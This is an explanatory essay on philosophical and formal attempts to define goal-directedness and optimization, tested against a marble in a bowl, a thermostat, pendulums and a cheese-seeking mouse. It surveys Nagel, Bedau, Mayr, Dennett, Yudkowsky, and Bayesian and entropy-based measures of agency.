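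They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for its response, and passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful, but a clock's is not, because its orderly motion leads to no final condition.

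The paper doesn't discuss marbles, but its first distinction usually excludes them. A marble rolls back using energy from the push that moved it up the side, whereas cold air in a heated room triggers the heater without powering it. The distinction fails to exclude a marble that has sat on a ledge inside the bowl for a week. A light tap sends it to the bottom, but the tap supplies hardly any of the energy. Since Rosenblueth and colleagues allow an active object to store energy from an earlier input, this marble seems to be active.

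Later authors disagree about whether the 1943 test concerns outward behaviour or inner organization. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) calls it behaviourist, which is how the 1943 paper describes itself. Bedau lists it among the accounts that rely on internal causes, because it ties purpose to negative feedback. The 1943 paper partly supports both readings. It claims that a frog striking at a fly gets no signals from the fly once the strike has begun. An experimenter could check this from outside by moving the fly in mid-strike, but the paper instead argues that nerve impulses would not have time to travel from the eye to the muscles.

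In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Richard Braithwaite relies more clearly on outward behaviour. He counts a system as goal-directed if it reaches its goal by different causal routes under different conditions, whatever happens inside it. Gerd Sommerhoff's test in *Analytical Biology* (1950) also depends on how a system would adapt to changed circumstances, but adds a formal condition on the variables involved. Ernest Nagel adopted that condition in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended it again in lectures in 1977. His test therefore places requirements on both a system's outward behaviour and its organization.

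Tugby's *Teleology* sets out Nagel's analysis. A system has parts whose states together determine whether it is in its goal state, G. The system is "directively organized" if, when one part changes in a way that would by itself take the system out of G, the other parts change so that it stays in G or returns to it. The more such changes it can make up for, the more directively organized it is. Nagel's main example is human blood, which stays about 90% water. After someone drinks a lot, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less of it.

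The marble meets this definition too. After someone moves it 2 centimetres up the side, it would stay there if its velocity remained zero. But its velocity changes, and it returns to the bottom.

### The equilibrium problem

Bedau calls the difficulty of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Marbles in bowls and swinging pendulums tend towards an equilibrium, and nearly everyone thinks they do so without having a goal. But the body's control of water also maintains an equilibrium, so a definition can't simply exclude every system that has one.

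One could accept all of these systems as goal-directed. Wiener and Rosenblueth came close to this in 1950, when they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of purposeful behaviour, and Tugby wonders why a ball in a bowl should not count as goal-directed to a low degree. Nagel worried that the concept would then apply to almost everything, and Bedau objects that it would give faulty systems the wrong goals. For example, the thermostat with the faulty sensor described earlier would have the goal of 15 °C instead of 20 °C.

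One could also say that an equilibrium is a goal only if people take an interest in it. Bedau objects that there were goal-directed animals before there were people, and that some undiscovered species surely have goals that nobody takes an interest in. Conversely, someone may care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, but that doesn't give the marble a goal.

That leaves the possibility that marbles and pendulums are too simple. Nagel adds a condition from Sommerhoff that the variables must be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. Nagel does not say clearly which variables he means, so Bedau tries several.

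### Which variables must be independent?

The simplest reading requires at least two independent variables that affect the system's behaviour. Bedau grants that this excludes the marble and an ideal pendulum. He may be conceding too much, because friction makes the marble's motion depend on its velocity, which can vary at any given position. He also finds other pendulums that meet the condition. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Another hangs from a balloon that rises and sinks with the air pressure, which slightly changes the strength of gravity. Temperature and air pressure are independent of gravity, yet neither pendulum has a goal. Most real pendulums also meet the condition, because they are affected by factors such as air resistance.

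Requiring at least two independent forces to *restore* the equilibrium is not enough to identify systems with goals. The requirement does distinguish the rubber and balloon pendulums, which only gravity returns to their lowest point, from the water in the blood, which the kidneys and the muscles both help to restore. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal.

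This condition also gives an unclear result for the thermostat. If the heater is the only restoring force, a room with a thermostat fails. If heat loss through the walls also counts, because it cools the room when the air gets too warm, the room passes, but so does a room whose heater always runs at constant power.

Here the conditions stop being about outcomes. With the rubber pendulum, an experimenter could discover the second variable by warming the rubber and watching the bob. The magnetic pendulum is different. For small swings, gravity pulls a bob back with a force of

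(m g / L) x

where m is the bob's mass, g the strength of gravity, L the length of the string and x the distance from the lowest point. Suppose the magnet adds an equal pull. The total is (2 m g / L) x, which is the same as the pull of gravity alone on a string half as long. If the two pendulums have the same mass and friction, they respond identically to every small push, but one has two restoring forces and the other has one. Someone could tell them apart by taking both to the Moon, where gravity is weaker. Both would still return to their lowest point, though, so the experiment would reveal what pulls the bobs and not any difference in whether they reach the supposed goal.

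To exclude balls and pendulums, theorists who had begun with behaviour started asking whether a system has distinct parts that make coordinated contributions. Tugby reports that the philosopher Justin Garson calls this general change a "mechanistic" turn.

Bedau next considers requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well as independent, since gravity and magnetism act on the bob separately. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the body's control of water. The kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water in the blood, and they are no more coordinated with each other than gravity is with the magnet. A house with one thermostat for the heater and another for the air conditioner would fail for the same reason.

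Nagel's explanation of why a pendulum fails suggests a different reading, under which the restoring forces must be independent of the *deflecting* ones. The marble does not meet this condition, because the distance that a push moves it determines how strongly the slope pushes it back. But the condition also excludes most systems that do have goals, as Nagel came to accept. A goal-directed system stays on course because its response matches the disturbance, and it would not be regulating anything if the two were independent. In the heated room from the first section, the heater has to replace 1,000 watts when it is 10 °C outside and 1,500 watts when it is 5 °C outside, so it runs for half the time in the first case and three-quarters in the second.

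In 1977 Nagel therefore made an exception for any balance that the system itself creates, but otherwise required the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent. His example is the Watt governor, whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature alone connects them. A thermostat also meets this requirement, because once it is disconnected, the heater can be on or off at any temperature.

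Bedau replies that one can disconnect a bowl too, by shattering it or slicing off its sides. A push on the marble then no longer produces a matching pull towards the middle. The balance depended on the bowl's shape as well as the laws of motion, just as the engine needed the governor, so the marble meets the requirement again.

Nagel might answer that the engine and the governor both survive being separated and can still vary, whereas a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. But a weight hanging on a spring would also meet this stricter requirement. The weight follows the same equation as the marble, and once someone unhooks it, any stretch of the spring can occur with any position of the weight.

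Bedau also discusses the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's suggestion that the causal link between deflecting and restoring forces must not be "simple and direct". This plausibly excludes the marble, but elaborate machinery can make any link indirect. Bedau imagines a pendulum with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber string whose temperature depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. This complicated system still has no goal. The condition may also exclude a basic thermostat, where the link is quite simple and direct because a metal strip bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact.

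These failures may mean that there is no objective difference. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) quotes a passage from Nagel's 1961 book in which he raises this possibility. Before Newton, people thought that stones fell and smoke rose because each was heading for its natural place. They stopped regarding these motions as goal-directed when physics improved, and Nagel left it open whether today's classifications are any more secure.

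*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) takes the doubt further by asking what the processes usually called goal-directed have in common, such as a tadpole turning into a frog, a salmon finding its home stream and an engine keeping its speed. We can learn how one of them works without learning anything about the others. Psychologists have found that people tend to see purpose where there is none, starting in childhood, so perhaps these processes only share a tendency to remind us of someone pursuing a goal. This would explain why it is so hard to find a physical condition that excludes the marble, though Okasha thinks a common inner mechanism might still turn up.

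### Does a goal have to benefit something?

Bedau thinks the marble's behavior isn't purposeful because it lacks value, not because it lacks complexity. The marble's return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anyone or anything, whereas a woodpecker benefits from finding grubs and the users of a steam engine benefit from its steady speed. To benefit in Bedau's sense, something must have interests of its own, regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. In this sense, water benefits a plant but not the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool would vanish without it.

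Bedau tests this diagnosis by adding a benefit while leaving the marble's motion unchanged. He imagines an animal that has a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ and keeps its balance as long as the object stays at the bottom. He also imagines people who put an ordinary marble and bowl on a surface to measure the surface's stability. In both cases the marble has a function, and Bedau considers it at least part of a goal-directed system. He denies that the larger system's complexity explains the change, since a marble in a complicated but lifeless solar system would still have no goal.

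The examples may show only that the marble gains a function. Tugby points out that coat pegs and fridge magnets have functions when people use them to pursue goals, but are too simple to pursue goals themselves. The measuring instrument could be like a coat peg, with the goal belonging entirely to its user.

The thermostat usually meets the value condition because the people in the room like to be warm. If they move away and leave the heating on, nobody benefits, yet the thermostat works as before. In a note, Bedau allows that it may be enough if a suitable person believed or intended the system to be of value. But a child might believe that a marble at the bottom of a bowl brings good luck. The marble's behavior would then be plastic, persistent and supposedly beneficial. Bedau considers value necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, so he can still deny that the marble has one, but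 he would need a further condition to explain why.

A weapon poses the opposite problem. Wiener and Rosenblueth pointed out in 1950 that a machine could persistently pursue victims its designer never meant it to harm. Killing them benefits nobody, and nobody thought it would, but if the weapon turns to follow them as they run, it seems to have a goal without value.

Bedau concludes that looking inside a system is never enough to settle whether it has a goal either. On his view, two identical bowls could differ in this respect because someone uses one as an instrument and the other lies forgotten in a cupboard. He thinks accounts based on negative feedback fail for reasons like those he gives against Nagel. But his pendulums don't establish this, because none of them has a part that registers the bob's position and compares it with a stored value. They are therefore not counterexamples to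 a definition that requires such a part.

### Natural law and programs

The biologist Ernst Mayr excluded the marble by asking what controls the process. He called processes "teleomatic" if they reach an end state automatically, through natural law, and "teleonomic" if a program guides them there. Okasha explains that Mayr mainly had in mind a genetic program, a set of instructions in an organism's DNA that evolved by natural selection. Mayr called a program open if experience can modify it and closed if it can't. Because the program exists before the process starts, it can explain movement towards a future state without any influence from the future.

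The marble is teleomatic in this scheme, since gravity and friction are enough to bring it to rest. A thermostat has no DNA, but Mayr also wanted to include some artefacts, such as clocks. Nagel objected that this makes the distinction unstable. The parts of a clock obey natural laws just as automatically as a marble does, so if being automatic excludes the marble, it should exclude the clock too. The same applies to the metal strip in a thermostat. Mayr could reply that somebody arranged the parts of the clock to produce a certain result, but a potter may also have arranged the shape of the bowl. (Rosenblueth and colleagues accepted that a clock is designed with a purpose, but denied that its behaviour is purposeful.)

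Suppes also describes Nagel's counterexample in the other direction. When a doctor taps below the kneecap, the leg kicks. A program controls this reflex, but Nagel would not call it goal-directed because the movement has no persistence. He also doubted that anyone could separate open from closed programs in practice.

Nagel's main objection was that nobody observes the program. People recognize that a salmon is heading for its home stream by watching it, without reading its DNA, and he took this as a reason to define goals by behaviour. Okasha finds the argument unconvincing because it confuses how we tell that something has a goal with what gives it one. The same confusion can affect definitions of optimization. We may have to judge from results that a machine is optimizing, but it doesn't follow that optimizing consists in producing those results.

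Okasha objects to Mayr for a different reason. Genes respond to signals from the cell and its surroundings, and development often depends on outside triggers, so the genome is not much like a program that starts and directs everything else. He would rather look for an inner state that *represents* the goal and helps bring it about. Such a state need not be conscious. An animal might compare its present condition with the represented one and reduce the difference. Okasha is unsure whether this could cover growth as well as behaviour, because covering growth would require genes to represent the adult body.

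### Goals that are never reached

Plasticity and persistence both assume that a system normally reaches its goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that much goal-directed behaviour never does, as when a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Braithwaite's account requires causal chains that end in the goal, and the cat's behaviour starts no such chain. If Braithwaite drops that requirement, the cat counts as having too many goals, since crouching would also be a reasonable way to begin an attack on a bird.

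The thermostat has the same problem in very cold weather. When it is −5 °C outside, the heater in the earlier example runs constantly and the room stays at 15 °C. Someone who watched the thermostat only on such days would conclude that its goal was 15 °C, although the dial is set to 20 °C.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds that defining goal-directedness by what a system *would* do fails in much the same ways as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility or solubility. Such counterfactual definitions are the obvious repair for outcome-based ones, since they cover a cat that would chase a mouse if one appeared and a thermostat whose room would be at 20 °C if the weather were milder.

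Sometimes the change used to test for a goal also stops the system from pursuing it. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but whenever one appeared, the cat's owner would bring out some salmon, which the cat prefers. The cat would then ignore the mouse. Similarly, some modern thermostats switch the heating off for a while when the temperature drops suddenly, because a sudden drop can mean that someone has opened a window. The heater would therefore not promptly correct such a drop, even though the thermostat is set to keep the room at 20 °C.

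The philosopher David Lewis proposed a remedy for dispositions, which Tugby applies to goals. One asks what the cat would do if a mouse appeared and the relevant features of the cat's mind and body stayed the same for long enough. This handles the salmon case, but the definition now refers to the cat's internal features.

Requiring independent forces also leaves two other kinds of counterexample. First, an outside obstacle can prevent the result while everything inside the system stays the same. For example, strange shadows might always make a bird of prey misjudge its attack and only wound its victim. The bird behaves as if it wanted to wound, although it is trying to kill. Second, a system may be ready to do something that is not its present goal. A cat waiting at a mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if there were one, but it isn't waiting for cream.

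One could add the condition that nothing gets in the way. Tugby replies that a complete list of possible obstacles would never end, and that defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the result makes the condition empty, since it would then mean only that the cat catches the mouse unless something stops it. He thinks the record of failed attempts justifies trying something else, though he doesn't claim to have proved that no counterfactual definition can work.

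Tugby instead treats goal-directedness as a real power of a system. This power explains facts about what the system would do, but does not consist in those facts. A cat can be directed at catching a mouse that never comes, just as a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. This view accounts for missing goals, though Tugby is not sure it covers goals that are impossible to achieve.

Neither approach excludes the marble. A marble stopped halfway down by a ledge would have reached the bottom if the ledge had not been there. It also has a power to roll downhill, whether or not it ever does. Tugby would count as goal-directed only powers that are sufficiently plastic and persistent, and he accepts that with a low threshold most or even all powers might qualify. The equilibrium problem then becomes one of where to set the threshold.

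Fred Adams suggested in 1979 that a system's goal is whatever it represents internally. The position of a thermostat's dial could represent 20 °C even on days when the room never gets that warm, while a marble has nothing comparable. Tugby doubts that a thermostat can literally represent anything, because representation seems to require something like a mind. Okasha is more hopeful, since cognitive scientists routinely describe unconscious parts of organisms as representing things. He thinks behaviour alone leaves the goal too uncertain, and he would refer directly to what is inside the system instead of adding hypothetical behaviour.

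### Error as the mark of a goal

Hill and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They think it is a mistake to build an explanation into the definition, because biologists should be free to discover whether a bird builds its nest by simple rules or with the help of memory and learning. They argue that goal-directed activity is distinctive because it can go right or wrong. For example, it can come too early or too late, or respond to the wrong thing.

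One of their examples is blood clotting. Small blood cells called platelets start a clot when they meet a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury to a blood vessel exposes. Platelets do not detect the injury itself, and Hill and colleagues call the sequence that stands in for it a marker. The marker is usually reliable, but a fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence without an injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

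Markers are useful because what matters is often too complex to detect or too slow to appear. Nutrients from a meal take hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would eat far too much. Its stomach stretches sooner, which helps end the meal in time. The physical form of a marker is fairly arbitrary. A different molecule would serve the platelets just as well if it appeared as reliably after an injury, and an animal can learn to treat a new sound or smell as a sign of food.

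Hill and colleagues write about living things, but their idea distinguishes the marble from the thermostat better than most of Nagel's conditions do. A thermostat responds to the temperature of its sensor, which serves as a marker for the temperature of the room. If someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the heater stays off while the room gets cold. The marble responds to the slope directly, without a marker. A magnet could hold it halfway up the side, but it would do so by exerting a force on the marble, not by altering a marker.

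Whether the thermostat has made a mistake, however, depends on its goal. With the faulty sensor, it fails to keep the room at 20 °C but still keeps its own reading at 20 °C. Hill and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting from goals they expect everyone to accept, such as staying alive. An ordinary thermostat has no such goal, so the standard for judging a mistake has to come from its dial or its users.

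The difficulty can arise even with living things. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down each day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. This probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators, with the light serving only as a cue. An experimenter could use a lamp to lure them to a depth where predators are waiting. The plankton would then have made a mistake if their goal is to avoid predators, but succeeded if it is to keep the light constant, and their movements would be the same either way.

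## Asking whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a mechanism does

The difference between a marble in a bowl and a system with a goal may lie in how we can best predict them, rather than in the physical difference that most of the philosophers in the previous section looked for. Assuming that a chess program is trying to win helps us predict its next move, but we can predict a marble's motion without assuming that it is trying to do anything. On this view, a system optimizes if a description of its goal predicts its behaviour better than a description of its mechanism does.

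### Dennett's stance and Yudkowsky's conditions

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the system's composition and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that the system works as its designer intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

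The intentional stance rarely gives exact predictions, but it can greatly narrow the possibilities. Dennett writes that a chess player typically has very many legal moves but only about half a dozen with any merit. Suppose there are 32 legal moves, and the player chooses equally often among six good ones. Identifying the move takes 5 bits if we know only the rules, and about 2.6 bits if we also assume that the player wants to win. Over 40 such moves, the assumption saves nearly 100 bits.

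For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just being a system about which this strategy makes many reliable predictions. He recognizes that this might include everything. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. He excludes the lectern because the assumption adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

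Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* sets similar conditions in terms of message length. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of later events by more than the length of the statement itself. There must also be no better description that doesn't mention optimization. His example is a coin that always lands heads. Recording 1,000 ordinary tosses takes 1,000 bits, and "the coin always wants to come up heads" would replace the whole record with one short sentence. But "the coin always comes up heads" shortens the record just as well without mentioning wants.

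According to Yudkowsky, a goal is the better description when we can disturb a system so much that we lose track of its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The builders in Flint's sealed chamber are an example. If someone removes a wall during the night, we can easily predict that the house will end up matching the blueprint, even though it is hard to predict which brick the builders will lay first in the morning.

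Like the lectern and the coin, the bottle cap fails these conditions because "it stays where it is" predicts everything it does. The ball in a smooth bowl fails because the equation of motion predicts each swing, including how far the ball overshoots the bottom, whereas a desire to be at the bottom would not explain why it overshoots at all.

The thermostat is harder to classify. Someone who doesn't know tomorrow's weather, or when people will open the windows, can't predict when the heater will run but can predict that the room will be at about 20 °C. That fits Yudkowsky's description of when a goal is useful. But they could make the same prediction from the rule "on below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C", without assuming a goal. Dennett calls the goal a handy crutch for people who don't understand machinery, and says engineers can manage without it. This may be one reason people disagree about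 whether a thermostat optimizes.

### A marble in a rough funnel

The requirement that no better description avoids talk of goals matters a great deal, as a simple example shows. Suppose a marble falls into a funnel with a bumpy inner surface and a cup under the spout. It hits 20 bumps on the way down, and each sends it left or right with equal probability. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths, and all of them end in the cup. If someone nudges the marble, it takes a different path but still lands in the cup. As with the builders, we can't predict its steps but are certain where it will end up.

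To exclude the marble, we need a description that doesn't mention a goal and is better than one that does. The obvious candidate is "it loses energy until it rests at the lowest point". Both this and "it wants to reach the cup" predict that the marble ends up in the cup. Neither helps predict its path, so both leave the same 20 bits unexplained, and they are about equally long.

The two descriptions make different predictions if the funnel has a dent deep enough to hold a slow marble. If the marble has the goal of reaching the cup, it should find a way out of the dent, but if it merely loses energy, it may come to rest there. Real marbles get stuck, so the energy description is better, provided that "the lowest point" means the lowest point the marble can reach without climbing. This restores the exclusion, but only by considering a different funnel, because the two descriptions predict the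 same result in a funnel without dents.

The same kind of description also fits a gradient descent program, which can get stuck in a shallow valley much as the marble gets stuck in a dent. If "it loses energy until it can't lose any more" shows that the marble isn't optimizing, then "it lowers the function until it can't lower it any more" should show the same about the program. Energy has the same role in the first description as the function has in the second, so we can't object that only the second describes optimization because it mentions an objective.

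### Agents and devices in a grid world

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. It calls a system a device if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimizes. Oesterheld had already used Bayes' theorem to compare possible goals with one another, whereas *Agents and Devices* compares descriptions that include a goal with descriptions that don't.

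The method starts with a record of the system's inputs and outputs. To model the system as a device, it uses a large set of weighted rules, each of which gives a probability for every possible next output. D, the probability of the record if the system is a device, is the weighted average of the probabilities that these rules assign to the recorded outputs.

For agents, it takes a set of goals and works out the best actions for each goal in the given environment. Real agents make mistakes, so the method assumes that the system chooses a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over the goals and over different values of ε gives A, the probability of the record if the system is an agent. If both kinds of description are equally plausible at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

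P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

For example, if A is 1/10 and D is 1/1,000, the probability that the system is an agent is 99%.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) fixed rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The table gives the penalties −ln D and −ln A, which are smaller when the description predicts the path better. A difference of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

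| Path of the triangle | Penalty as a device | Penalty as an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
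| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route to the magenta balloon makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The roundabout route to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence of an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. Random movement is hard to predict whether it is modelled as an agent or as a device, and the method gives a 92% probability that it comes from a device.

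These results depend on which descriptions the researchers allowed. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only if agents can switch goals. When Orseau and colleagues required a single goal throughout, the penalty for describing it as an agent rose from 30.3 to 92.1, which makes a device far more probable. They also mention that one might say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but this was not one of the four goals, so the comparison shows only that a simple reaction explains its path better than the pursuit of a balloon does.

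Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples without calculating anything. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that proposes moves in the game of Go, can play well without looking ahead. Even so, "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than its mechanism, which requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The thermostat is "on the knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

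If the rule and the goal predict every switch of the thermostat's heater equally well, further observation never changes the odds between them, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent depends entirely on the initial weights. A common choice is to halve a description's weight for each additional bit of length. If stating the goal takes three bits more than stating the rule, the thermostat has a one in nine chance of being an agent.

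The general version of the method has another difficulty, because it allows every rule that a computer could follow, including "work out the best action for this goal and take it". Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of a planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing rules that take a long time to compute. Agents would then have an unfair advantage, because the method doesn't count the time their planning takes, and everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. That may be reasonable, but it is a choice about how to design the method, and it can affect whether a system is classed as an agent.

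### Someone who has the source code

Filan wanted to recognize an optimizer from its source code, which gave him a practical reason to reject this kind of test. Anyone who has the code can calculate the system's behaviour without assuming a goal. If a system counted as an optimizer only when no description predicted its behaviour better than a goal did, it would stop counting as one as soon as someone obtained the code.

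Yudkowsky accepts this consequence. He calls his conditions epistemic, meaning they concern what an observer knows and can work out, and says a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine. One commenter on Filan's argument went further and claimed that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. The commenter argued that bubbles in boiling water look rather like living things and stop seeming like agents only because we understand the physics.

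Filan replied with the example of UCB, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. It adds a bonus to each machine's average payoff so far, with a larger bonus for machines it has tried less often, and plays the machine with the highest total. Filan can completely understand a physical implementation of UCB and build another, yet it still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm. This is a good objection to defining optimization by the observer's ignorance, because programmers who know exactly how their search algorithm works usually still think of it as searching.

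### Frames of reference and goals that fit everything

The answer can depend on more than the observer's knowledge. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior choices. The paper starts from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It argues that each of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

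A thermostat's boundary could enclose only the sensor and switch, or the heater as well. Whether the thermostat causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in the causal model. It adapts to the cold if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its switching rule counts. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° seems to have the goal of setting it to 20°. A rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A "goal" that gives every outcome the same score is consistent with any behaviour.

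This shows that we have to make some choices before we can say whether something is an agent, but some choices may be better than others. Abel and colleagues mention predictive usefulness as a possible way to choose a frame. The comparison with physics is incomplete. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but exact rules convert a speed in one frame to a speed in another, so observers can agree about what each will measure. Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of their frames to later work, and nobody has yet given the corresponding rules for agency.

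McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that a goal can fit almost any system. They describe a system by how its outputs depend on its earlier inputs, and pair it with an imagined environment that can signal success. A goal fits the system if no other behaviour would be more likely to produce that signal at least once. They show that for any deterministic system there is an environment in which its actual behaviour is uniquely optimal.

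We imagine an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. A bottle cap then behaves like an ideally rational agent who believes that any movement would make success impossible. A heater control that tosses a coin can't be uniquely optimal in this way, because it mixes several fixed patterns of switching, and each of those patterns would do just as well. (This can change if we compare only systems with limited memory.) The theorem therefore distinguishes deterministic systems from random ones, and the cap, the ball and the thermostat are all deterministic.

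Orseau and colleagues hoped that behaviour could distinguish agents from non-agents, but the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses this result to question whether it can even in principle. The result is a serious problem for a definition that requires only that *some* goal fits. It is less serious for a test based on length, because the invented goal has to contain a complete copy of the system's behaviour and so is no shorter. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent by such a goal would often be fruitful, and they consider it a crucial gap that their framework provides no way to judge when one description is better than another. However, they see it as a strength that several goals can fit the same system, because they think observers can choose how to apply the intentional stance as well as whether to apply it.

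### A measure that compares a goal with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to quantify Dennett's idea. In its simplest example, a mouse stands between two places and can see which one contains cheese. It goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 point and missing it is worth −1.

We first need to know what to expect from a mouse that wants cheese but isn't perfect at getting it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible about the mouse. In this example, that behaviour makes the probability of each action proportional to

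e^(β × expected points)

where β shows how strongly the goal governs the choice. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and if β is infinite, it always takes the best action. We then look for the β that best predicts the real mouse. It goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 when e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8, which gives β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

The last step compares this prediction with a blind guess. The score is the average logarithm of the predicted probability, minus the logarithm of 1/2:

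0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Doubling the points doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world, where an agent had to reach a corner of a grid without the wind blowing it off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent act at random more often. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high, however, when a program searched for whichever goal fitted best, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so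 looked as if it wanted only those.

The measure doesn't compare the goal with a mechanism, though. Suppose the ball's "decision" is whether it accelerates left or right, and its goal is to get closer to the lowest point. It always accelerates towards the middle, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The thermostat also scores 0.69 if its decision is whether to run the heater and we ignore the margin around the set point. These scores correctly reflect that the goal predicts the choices much better than a coin toss does, but the ball's law of motion and the thermostat's switching rule predict them just as well.

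Other choices of variables give different results. If we treat the side of the bowl where the ball starts as its decision, the ball scores 0, because it ends up at the bottom either way. The cap scores 0 if it has only one possible action, but 0.69 if we say that it can choose open or closed and always chooses closed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on such choices, so they regard a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. They also note that every deterministic system gets the highest score if its goal can concern its own actions, much as every such system is optimal for some goal in the theorem about imagined environments.

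### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They begin with variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that looks for cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. Seeking cheese is also indistinguishable from moving at random if an immovable stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

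These cases are less damaging than they seem. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, which covers the missing cheese and the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether this proof also covers the black hole, but the formula gives 0 there too. If both actions are worth the same number of points, every value of β predicts a random choice, which is no better than a blind guess. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, which seems right, because we can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese from the route it takes when the cheese is missing.

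The objection about the exact content of a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. We can separate some of these by changing the experiment, such as by offering bread, but there are always finer distinctions. The thermostat's goal might be to keep the room at 20 °C, keep its sensor at 20 °C, or keep the occupants comfortable. Putting a candle beside the sensor would separate the first two. An occupant with a fever would help with the third, but we could then ask whether the goal was the comfort of most people on most days.

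Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculation soon becomes impractical when several agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a real limitation, but goals can be difficult to measure without being subjective, just as the weather can be difficult to calculate.

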